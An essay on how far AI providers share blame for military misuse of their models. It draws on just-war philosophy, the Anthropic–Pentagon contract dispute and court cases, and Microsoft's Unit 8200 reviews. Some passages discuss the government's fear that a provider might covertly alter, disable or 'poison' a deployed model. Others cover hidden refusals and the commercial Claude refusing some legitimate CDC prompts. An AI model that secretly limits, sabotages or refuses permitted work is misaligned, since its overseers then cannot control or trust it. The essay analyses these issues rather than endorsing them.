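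As written, the formula gives a positive score to someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing, although Lepora and Goodin do not count such a person as complicit. Sharing a shoplifter's purpose also adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, because the shared-purpose term doesn't depend on badness. Both problems disappear if the formula applies only to contributors and that term also includes badness. A deeper problem is that badness has no unit, so two honest people can score the same contract very differently, though they can at least see which factor they disagree about.

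### Lawful strikes in an unjust war

Suppose the invading army in the opening example uses the company's software to find a barracks, and kills forty border guards in their beds. The strike is lawful, but whether it wrongs the guards is one of the main disputes in the ethics of war.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the traditional answer that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. According to passages quoted in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they endanger others, even if they have committed no crime. Jeff McMahan, the leading critic of this view, argues in *Individual Liability in War* that killing in war falls under the same principles as individual self-defence. A householder who picks up a bat against a burglar does not lose his right to life by endangering the burglar. On this reasoning, the guards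 were in the householder's position, the lawful strike wronged them, and the company contributed to the wrong.

Walzer's view helps the company less than it may seem to. He excuses soldiers partly because states conscript them, train them to obey and tell them little. Executives face no such pressure. They negotiate for months with legal advice, and if they decline they lose revenue. Walzer also holds political leaders responsible for starting an unjust war, so someone who accepts his view can excuse an invading soldier and still blame a company that knowingly helped the leaders invade.

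According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of McMahan's allies would leave the law of war much as it is, but they think individuals should follow their conscience when it conflicts with that law. A company's statement that its customer complies with IHL would therefore not settle the moral question for them.

It can be hard to know whether a war is unjust. Both sides usually claim to be defending themselves, and a supplier may sign a five-year contract before anyone expects the war. A company deserves little blame if it judges a close case honestly and carefully but gets it wrong. A company that supplied an army in peacetime does not become an accomplice on the day that army invades, but it does then have to decide whether to keep sending updates.

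### Could anyone justly attack a supplier?

Some philosophers think a civilian can lose her moral right not to be harmed if she is responsible for a wrongful threat and harming her is necessary to stop it. They call this being liable to defensive harm. Whether she is liable is a separate question from whether she is directly participating in hostilities under IHL, and the answers can differ.

Walzer separates workers who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from those who make what soldiers need to live, such as bread. He would allow attacks on munitions workers, but only at the factory. In a passage that First Things' *Fruit Trees* reproduces, he groups power and water with food because everyone needs them. A general model that a ministry uses for summaries and payroll looks more like electricity, while a version that the provider has adapted to rank targets looks more like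 a shell.

Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, rejects Walzer's line because hungry soldiers cannot fight either. In the passages that Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) quote in *Causal Contribution in War*, she asks instead whether each person's own contribution is significant enough. She thinks tightening screws on tank engines is not a significant enough contribution, but taking charge of negotiating and drafting the factory's sales contracts with the army might be. IHL would protect that negotiator from attack, as it protects the chief executive who renews a contract. If Fabre is right, the executive may have a weaker moral claim to protection than most of the engineers.

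Beebee and Kaiserman try to measure how much each cause contributes to a harm. They take the probability of the harm given one cause and the background circumstances, and divide it by the sum of such probabilities for all the causes. Suppose a commander's order and a provider's ranking together produce a wrongful strike. The strike was 90 percent likely given the order alone, because another model could have replaced the provider's, and 20 percent likely given the ranking alone. The ranking's share is 0.2 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 18 percent. Without a replacement, the order alone might have made the strike only 30 percent likely, and the ranking's share would rise to 40 percent.

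The same work can be a large contribution one week and a small one the next. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that no neat moral line separates screw-tighteners from truck drivers, or either from soldiers. They more or less concede that an enemy could not calculate each person's share in practice.

McMahan argues that civilians should generally not be attacked, because they contribute little to the threat and attacking them would do little to reduce it. He makes an exception for people with unusual influence, such as the United Fruit Company executives who pressed the US government to overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. He thinks they might have been liable even to lethal attack. An AI company that merely fills an order is very different from United Fruit, but one that lobbied for a war to sell its software would be similar.

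Seth Lazar, who defends civilian immunity in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), thinks theories that base liability to attack on individual responsibility face a dilemma. If only a large degree of responsibility makes a person liable, most soldiers on the unjust side are not liable either, since many of them do very little. If a small degree is enough, most civilians become legitimate targets. His own defence of immunity relies partly on risk, because an attacker who kills civilians is much more likely to kill someone innocent than one who kills soldiers. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, denies that liability requires causal responsibility at all, which would make it even harder to limit who may be targeted.

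Lazar's argument applies strongly to an AI provider. In an office of 500 people, perhaps five chose the contract and knew its purpose, but a missile would kill whoever was at work. Killing those five would also seldom stop the customer from using a model it already has. A few executives may be liable to attack in theory, but it is very hard to imagine an attack that would meet the moral conditions.

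### "Someone else would supply it"

The argument that a rival would have given the same help is mostly irrelevant in law. It deserves more attention morally, because a provider's refusal protects no victims if a rival gives the same help instead.

The best version of the argument that a rival would supply the system anyway uses numbers. Suppose a targeting system leads to 100 wrongful deaths a year that would not happen without it. If the provider refuses to supply it, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival replaces it after a month with an equally good one, and a 10 percent chance that nobody does that year. Refusing saves about 17 lives on average. Now suppose the rival is careless, and its system would cause 130 such deaths a year. Refusing would then lead to about seven more deaths on average, and a conscientious company could have a real reason to stay.

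Most companies that make this argument are not keeping a contract from a careless rival, or have never checked whether they are. Gardner adds that people can justify a wrong only by reasons they acted on. An arms dealer who sells for profit cannot defend himself by pointing to the sales he took from his competitors, because he did not sell in order to prevent them. A critic could fairly reply that the dealer's motives don't matter to the victims or change which choice has the better result, but blame depends on motives too. A company that took the contract to keep out a careless rival should be able to show what it does more carefully, and should be willing to leave if a better supplier appears.

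A related excuse is that each person's part is tiny. Jonathan Glover answered it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each bandit stealing one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Ashamed, the bandits switch to each taking one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any single bandit took, but the villagers all go hungry as before. Likewise, dividing the work on a wrongful system equally among a thousand employees does not make the wrong any smaller.

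### "The military decides"

Officers choose the targets, know things the supplier cannot know, and answer for their mistakes. If suppliers were always responsible for what others freely chose to do with their products, the makers of maps, trucks and radios would share the blame for every massacre in which they were used. In *The Dissipation of Liability*, Kelly defends a similar theory, known as intervening agency, to help explain why non-combatants should be immune from attack.

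In Gardner's example, a hitman chooses freely and could change his mind after taking the money, but the man who paid him is still an accomplice. Similarly, the officer's decision makes the officer the killer, but it does not reduce any blame the supplier bears for helping, because blame is not a fixed sum divided between them.

The officer's choice reduces the supplier's blame, because it puts the supplier further from the harm and usually makes its contribution less essential. How much it reduces the blame depends on how real the choice was. An officer takes over the decision if he spends an hour with the imagery and rejects a third of the suggestions, but not if he approves nearly every name within seconds. A company that sells its product on speed is in a weak position to cite his judgement in its defence afterwards.

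### "An elected government should judge, not a company"

Unlike the people who run companies, ministers can be voted out of office and see secret intelligence. If a few companies supply the best models and each decides which wars deserve them, a handful of unelected people acquire something like a veto over national defence. The freedom that lets a company refuse to help with a war people oppose would also let a company whose owners admire the aggressor refuse to help the country under attack.

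This is a good argument against sabotage, secret limits on a model, and companies that switch off a system in the middle of a battle to decide its outcome, but it's weaker against openly declining a contract. A government that is turned down can hire someone else, build its own system or ask the legislature for power to compel the company. The company has withheld its own labour and left the public decision to the government.

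Elections also give only limited moral permission. They let a government decide on behalf of its voters, and the people being bombed usually did not vote. An appeal to elections cannot justify a provider in helping a dictatorship, and it does little to justify helping a foreign democracy, where the provider's fellow citizens have no say.

The lawyers in Kutz's example show how deference can go wrong inside an elected government. Officials could cite the lawyers' approval of the interrogation policy, and the lawyers could say they had not made the policy. Each group could rely on the other's judgement without anyone taking responsibility for the torture. The same could happen when a company defers to the government while the government praises the company's safeguards.

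It seems reasonable for a provider to defer to an elected government on close questions, such as whether a disputed threat justified a war or whether a particular strike was proportionate. Deference is much harder to defend when the provider has specific evidence of deliberate attacks on civilians, because no electoral mandate covers such attacks.

### "Better analysis spares civilians"

This defence goes further than the others because it claims that the contract does good. A commander without good intelligence may destroy a whole block of flats to kill one fighter, and better analysis might let him hit only one flat, or show him that the fighter has left. On that view, a company that refuses to help avoids involvement at the expense of the people in the other flats.

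Whether better analysis reduces civilian deaths depends on how the army uses it. Suppose an army kills 0.5 civilians per strike and makes 200 strikes, so 100 civilians die. Better analysis reduces the figure to 0.3 per strike, but it also finds targets faster, and the army makes 1,000 strikes, killing 300 civilians. The total falls only if the army makes no more than 333 strikes. The Somalia figures don't support the defence that better analysis saves civilians, since both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rose after Maven arrived.

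More strikes may be worth the harm they do if they shorten a just war. In an unjust war they mostly add to the wrong, and the defence of them also leaves out the soldiers the invader had no right to kill.

Even if a provider's system saves more civilians than it kills, Lepora and Goodin would still call the contract an evil, though a lesser one. Food delivered to a warlord's camp may save refugees and also feed his fighters, and they think the aid agency should admit both. A provider that has never asked its customer how many civilians the system has saved or killed is relying on a justification it has not tried to check.

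### Cases B, C and F

The table scores each factor in the formula from 0 to 1. A deliberate attack on a group of civilians scores 1 for badness. Responsibility is voluntariness multiplied by the two kinds of knowledge, the simplest way to make it zero if any of the three is missing. Shared purpose is zero throughout, assuming the managers only want the revenue. The scores are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

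| Case, and the wrong | Voluntary | Knew, or should have, of the contribution | Knew, or should have, of the wrong | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: deliberate attack, customer with a clean record | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: deliberate attack, customer notorious for them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C: deliberate attack hidden from the provider | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
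| C: careless killing after a rushed review | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| F: deliberate attack after credible warnings | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

In case B, the contribution is small, because a summary of intercepted calls is several steps from a strike and many other tools could produce the same summary. If the customer is respectable, the managers had no reason to suspect anything and are not to blame. If newspapers have reported for months that the ministry's forces deliberately kill civilians, the managers should at least have asked what the account was for. They are then somewhat to blame, though much less than anyone who adapted a model for the purpose.

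In case C, the managers know that officers rank targets with their model, so they know they are contributing to strikes. They cannot see a deliberate attack planned on a classified network, and nobody has a duty to know what they cannot discover. But managers who understood the error rate and advertised thousands of targets a day could have foreseen that hurried reviews would lead to careless killing. Half a point for knowledge may be too generous or too harsh, depending on what the army promised about checking targets.

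Case F has the same software, customer and contribution as case C, the hidden attack. The only difference is that warnings raise knowledge of the wrong from 0 to 0.9, which raises blame from 0 to 0.36. Managers who left the reports unread would score about the same, since they could and should have read them. A criminal court would probably need proof that the managers actually knew.

Two changes would reduce the score in case F. If several equally good models were available, the contribution might fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the blame to 0.18. If the government legally compelled the company to continue, voluntariness might fall to 0.2 and the blame to about 0.07. The prospect of losing a large customer does not count as legal compulsion.

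The scores change again if the wrong is an unjust war instead of a single attack. Secrecy hides individual strikes from the provider in case C, but the war is public. Suppose the war is 100 times as bad as one deliberate attack, the provider contributed 1 percent to it, and the evidence of aggression was strong enough for a knowledge score of 0.8. The blame comes to 0.8 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.8, more than twice the score for one attack in case F. Case F would also score higher if the managers were held responsible for all the attacks that followed the renewal. But the calculation suggests that a provider that carefully investigates reports of unlawful strikes, but never asks whether its customer should be fighting, may be neglecting the larger part of its moral responsibility.

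## What a provider can do to limit its part

A provider controls its own terms, software and staff, and it can stop selling, but it cannot choose its customer's targets and often cannot see them after delivery. The table applies seven measures to case C, in which the provider adapts a model for a government's classified networks and officers use it to rank targets. The table leaves out moving military work to separate servers, because that protects buildings and other customers but changes none of these answers.

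| Measure | On a classified network | Staff's direct participation | Knowledge of a crime | Moral complicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | A promise the provider cannot check | No change | No change | Slightly less |
| Clauses on reporting | Work through people with clearances | No change, unless staff approve particular uses | More | Less, if managers act on what they learn |
| Built-in refusals | Work if the provider trains them in before delivery | No change, unless staff tailor them to a mission | No change | Less |
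| Logging and review | Works only if the customer shares its logs | No change, unless staff review requests live | More | Less, if managers act on what they learn |
| Limits on live support | Work fully | Less | Less | Less |
| Separate legal review | Needs lawyers with clearances | No change, unless they clear particular targets | More | Less, if managers follow the advice |
| Suspension and exit | The provider withholds updates, support and renewal | Ends | Earlier knowledge remains | Less for later strikes |

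### Usage terms and "any lawful use"

A usage policy lists things customers promise not to do with a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how little Anthropic could do to enforce its policy at the Pentagon. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs software that detects harmful requests and sometimes intervenes. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the policy was a purely contractual limit.

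It was also narrow. The version for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, call these limits "quite minimal" because they presumably allow mass surveillance of everyone else and may not restrict AI targeting support. Neither ban applies to case C, where officers approve the strikes.

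In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

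Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would take one of two actions. He would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to the country and shutting it out of defence work, or he would treat it as essential to the country and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

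Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, with Claude still in Maven. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

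OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memorandum. Google and xAI also have Pentagon contracts, and Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so they presumably accepted the same wording.

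For the strikes that could make a provider an accomplice, the Pentagon's term "any lawful use" is in one respect stricter than a ban on autonomous weapons. A deliberate attack on civilians is never lawful, so it would breach the Pentagon's term, but it would not breach the ban if an officer had approved it. However, the customer decides what is lawful unless the contract names somebody else, and Dorsey and colleagues put the question of who decides at the centre of the dispute.

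### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a hearing. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She read it as applying to covert acts, not to an open dispute over contract terms. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. By the summer it was arguing only that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

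The federal appeals court in Washington considered the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion because it did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised.

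The two judgments are hard to reconcile on whether that fear was reasonable, but both can stand because they concern different statutes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear it. At the start of December, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

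*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the government's position. Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That worry is fair for controls a customer cannot see, but less persuasive for Anthropic's two bans, which the Pentagon had known about for two years and the company could not enforce.

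Limits like these can be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The two exclusions it kept would not have stopped any officer-approved strike in Iran. The dispute changed the three answers in the table very little until the Pentagon replaced Claude, which ended Anthropic's contribution.

### Clauses that bring facts to the provider

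A usage policy forbids certain uses, but a contract can also require the customer to report certain information to the provider. The provider might ask for a short account of every serious incident involving its system, or for notice when the customer changes how officers review targets. On a classified network, someone with a clearance has to receive these reports. In case C, the provider may have a contract only with the integrator, not with the army, so the integrator has to get the same commitment from its own customer.

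A contract clause requiring customers to account for incidents is useful mostly because it makes a refusal more informative. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a reported strike was a deliberate attack on civilians. It asks the customer, who replies that the matter is classified. If innocent customers answer that way 80 percent of the time and guilty ones 95 percent, the reply raises the provider's estimate only to 34 percent. If the contract has always included the clause, and innocent customers therefore refuse 10 percent of the time and guilty ones 60 percent, the same reply raises the estimate to 72 percent.

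The figures are invented, but the effect is general. A provider learns almost nothing from asking an unexpected question, and asking can cause offence. By Michael's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection, and Michael pointed to no attempt to stop anything. The Pentagon still listed the question among its reasons for distrust. A clause naming who may ask such questions, and whom they may ask, would make them routine.

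A clause that has the military call the provider in real time when it wants an exception to a ban is dangerous for the provider's own staff. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed this arrangement to the Pentagon in December 2025, and he took it as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Whatever Anthropic meant, an employee who takes such a call during an operation learns what the mission is, and her approval may be what allows a particular attack to go ahead. Under the ICRC's guidance, her approval looks a lot like an integral part of the operation. The provider can avoid this problem by settling exceptions by category months beforehand.

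### Refusals built into the model

A provider can train a model to decline certain requests, and unlike monitoring, the training still works after delivery. Deployed Claude models are static, so changing one means replacing it with a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test first. The provider therefore has to train in any refusals before the customer tests the model.

Refusals catch plainly criminal requests, such as an order to list fighters' relatives so that troops can kill them. They catch few of the more common unlawful strikes, because a request to rank forty sets of coordinates looks the same whether the buildings are barracks or flats. Refusals can also block legitimate work. A model that would not discuss hospitals, for example, could not help planners avoid hitting one. In 2025 Claude's commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease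 Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem.

After the Washington judgment, secrecy about refusals is a legal risk in itself. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government's lawyer raised the possibility of restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of". A provider should write its refusals down and let the customer test them. A hidden refusal is also hard to defend morally, because it overrides an elected government without giving anyone a chance to object.

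General refusals don't affect the staff's protection from attack, because they are part of the product's design, but refusals tailored to a particular operation may weaken it. Suppose a headquarters sends the provider tonight's target list and asks an engineer to block anything within 200 metres of the hospitals in that town. She wants to protect patients, and her changes only remove targets. But her settings determine which strikes can go ahead, so she is helping to plan a specific attack, and an enemy could reasonably treat her as a participant. The provider can protect the patients equally well by building a tool into which officers enter their own no-strike list.

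### Logging, and Microsoft's two reviews

The best evidence of what a provider can learn without reading a customer's data comes from Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. For its first review, Microsoft (2025) interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May 2025 it reported no evidence of harm in Gaza or of a breach of its terms. The review did not cover the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

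On 6 August *The Guardian* reported the stored calls. Nine days later Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. Smith told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the review had used the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and not the ministry's files. Those records were enough to support parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. By then Microsoft had told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions.

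Two reviews, both relying largely on Microsoft's own staff and documents, reached different results within about four months. A newspaper had made precise allegations in the meantime. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft could not look up because of its privacy commitments. If the reports are right that the arrangement dated from 2021, Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance had no effect for years because nobody was checking compliance.

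The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* objects that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft says it does not read customers' files in such investigations, and customers such as hospitals and banks have good reason to want that rule. As a result, neither review could establish whether the stored calls had helped anyone choose a target. A middle course would be to monitor how much data customers store. Without listening to any recordings, a provider can notice that one military customer is storing thousands of terabytes of audio and ask why.

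Under the customary standard, a manager who knows of a crime and keeps helping is guilty where an ignorant one is not. Monitoring can give managers that knowledge, but avoiding it is a poor way to limit liability. An executive who already has suspicions and avoids the logs risks a finding of wilful blindness, and she is morally answerable for what she should have known anyway. Knowledge harms only the managers who keep helping. But a company that starts monitoring before deciding what it will do about a bad result is creating evidence for prosecutors to use against it.

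The role of the employees who read the logs also matters. An employee who reviews last month's requests contributes to no attack, but one who releases or blocks requests as they arrive is in much the same position as the person who answers Anthropic's hypothetical phone call. OpenAI's plan to involve cleared employees could put them in either position, depending on whether they review patterns or individual requests.

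### Keeping staff out of live operations

The provider can limit what its own employees do without anyone else's cooperation, so this measure works as well on a classified network as anywhere else. A rule based on the content of the work is better than one based on distance or delay. Under such a rule, staff may fix the product, train users and answer general questions, but they may not work on a named target or a scheduled strike. If the armed force needs that work, it can use its own personnel or commission the provider's engineer as an officer.

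Microsoft decided Israel's emergency hostage requests case by case. It presents this as careful oversight, and ethically it probably was. But each approval required someone to understand a particular operation well enough to judge it, which brought the approvers closer to the fighting than a blanket refusal would have. Helping to rescue hostages may justify that, but the company should then choose who makes these decisions and warn them that the role brings them closer to the fighting.

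Keeping staff away has a drawback too, because the engineer at headquarters is the person most likely to hear that something is wrong. Without her, the provider depends more on the reporting clauses. Staff who hold a foreign government's clearance raise a related problem, since they may learn things they cannot tell their managers. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft announced changes in June 2026 to how it oversees such employees. Microsoft had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. An anonymous report still puts the company on notice, so someone senior has to read it.

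### Legal review and "lawful by design"

A provider can have lawyers who don't depend on sales review a military contract before signing it. They can ask what the system is for, who checks its output, how the customer has behaved in earlier wars and whether it should be fighting the current one. Their advice helps limit moral complicity because it gives managers information they should have, and if managers ignore it, there is a record that they knew. The review should cover the system but not individual targets, because a company lawyer who clears targets is helping to plan attacks.

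Many states now want compliance with IHL built into military AI from the start, under the slogan "lawful by design". Bruun and Goussac, both of SIPRI, describe several things this could mean. Engineers could translate legal rules into code, as in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" for weapons. States could carry out legal reviews during design, or hold companies to common standards. Designers make choices with legal consequences, such as the threshold at which software classifies something as a target and which data to train and test it on.

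Bruun and Goussac support the aim but warn that states may come to rely too much on industry. Few companies claim any expertise in IHL, and the subject is largely missing from the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic. Compliance also depends on circumstances that designers don't control, so a carefully built system can still contribute to violations when untrained staff use it in a setting it was not made for. The duty to respect IHL rests primarily with states. Bruun and Goussac want states to keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose legally relevant information.

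The case of the school in Minab supports their warning. A well-designed product can flag old data, but the military and Palantir each seem to have assumed that the other was checking. A provider helps its customer and itself by stating in writing which checks its product does not perform.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the standard most technology companies cite for their own conduct. They are not legally binding by themselves. Under the principles, every business should respect human rights, as well as IHL in armed conflict, and what it should do after a harm depends on how it is connected to that harm.

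| Connection to the harm | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Analysts in case E skip a required check and send a clinic's coordinates to a crew that fires without further review | Stop, and make amends |
| Contributes to it | The engineer in case D tunes a ranking that officers use against civilians | Stop contributing, press the customer to change, and help make amends |
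| Is directly linked to it through a product or customer | Officers in case C misuse a system in a way the provider could not foresee | Press the customer to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

The standard for these categories is lower than for criminal liability. A company can be "contributing" to a harm without proof of a guilty mind, and the harm need not be a crime. A company can also move from one category to another by failing to act. The UN human rights office has said that a bank could come to be contributing to a continuing harm linked to its services if it learns of the harm and, over time, takes no reasonable steps in response. By the same reasoning, an AI provider could move from case C to case F.

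The UN's experts on business and human rights expect companies to carry out heightened due diligence in conflict. Besides asking whether its product may harm people, a company should study the conflict, including who is fighting, over what, and how its product changes the balance between the sides. It should repeat this assessment whenever the fighting changes, and plan in advance how it would withdraw. A provider that follows this advice has to consider whether its customer is the aggressor. Careful due diligence doesn't guarantee protection from liability, but it can make a guilty mind much harder to prove.

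In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft commits to identifying harms it may cause, contribute to or be directly linked with, but it does not place its dealings with Unit 8200 in any of these categories. It promises to strengthen its reviews before national security contracts and to reconsider what should trigger extra scrutiny in conflict zones. Investors have disagreed about whether this is enough. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its due diligence works, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). In a new proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice group, argues that the reported misuse suggests Microsoft's due diligence is ineffective.

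### Suspension and exit

Microsoft could end services in September 2025 because it ran them, but it disabled only certain storage and AI subscriptions that one unit of Israel's defense ministry used. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. The ministry remains a customer for software, cloud and AI services, and Microsoft still helps to protect Israel's networks. In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking the company to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft published a summary in June and kept the rest of the contract.

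According to press reports at the time, the ministry planned to move the recordings to a competitor's cloud. If it did, the suspension may not have protected Palestinians' privacy for long. It still ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls, which matters for blame and for any later charge of complicity. Whether it reduced harm depends on how much time and capability the unit lost in the move, which is not public.

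A provider in case C cannot switch the model off, so it exits by sending no new versions, giving no support and declining to renew. The old model may keep running for years. Leaving does not undo the provider's earlier help, but it stops the provider from adding to it. On Schmitt's view, leaving can also protect staff who have taken part in hostilities, since a public exit is about as clear as a withdrawal can be.

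An abrupt exit can also hurt people. If planners have come to rely on the same interface to identify schools and clinics to avoid, removing it mid-campaign may make them more likely to hit those sites. Amodei's offer of an orderly handover was sensible for that reason. The government may also refuse to let a provider leave. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Such compulsion reduces moral blame, but the Rome Statute accepts duress as a defense only for threats of death or serious bodily harm. Managers who believe their customer is deliberately killing civilians would have to challenge the order in court, and would be unwise to treat it as an excuse.

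### When a credible report arrives

If the provider in case C receives a detailed report that one army unit has used its system to bomb the homes of people the unit knew to be civilians, these steps would put the managers in a defensible position.

1. Record what arrived and when, stop all deletion of related records, and give the matter to a named director who does not earn anything from the contract. What the company does from this date on is what a court would examine.

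2. Check whether the report can concern the provider's model. That needs the unit, the date, the version in use and the step in the targeting chain. A strike from a month when the platform ran a rival's model is not the provider's case, though it says something about the customer.

3. Decide what the report alleges. An honest mistake calls for a better product, and a careless practice calls for better review. Only a deliberate or reckless attack raises complicity in a war crime.

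4. Put written questions to the customer, through the integrator if necessary, with a deadline of perhaps fourteen days. Ask how officers checked the targets, whether anyone is investigating and whether the practice has stopped. Do not send an engineer into the operations room to find out, because she may end up working on the next strike.

5. Until the answer comes, hold back whatever would make another such strike easier, such as new versions, tuning and extra capacity. Keep supplying general fixes that protect civilians, such as warnings about old data.

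6. Decide on the day fixed. If the explanation is specific and fits the other evidence, continue and write down why. If the unit was careless, continue only if the customer changes its review and agrees to report on it. If the directors believe that the attacks were deliberate, stop updates and support for that use and refuse renewal, whatever the contract is worth.

7. If the customer or the government forbids a withdrawal, go to court, and let employees who object move to other work.

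The customer will most likely reply to the questions in step 4 that the answers are classified. Without a reporting clause, this proves little, as the calculation above suggests, and the provider should not treat it as a confession. The provider should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the customer, such as satellite images, survivors' accounts or the work of groups like Airwars, and offer to have an outsider with security clearance examine the records. If the customer rejects that offer and the independent evidence holds up, the directors will probably believe the report, and from then on they will be knowingly helping the customer with each new update.
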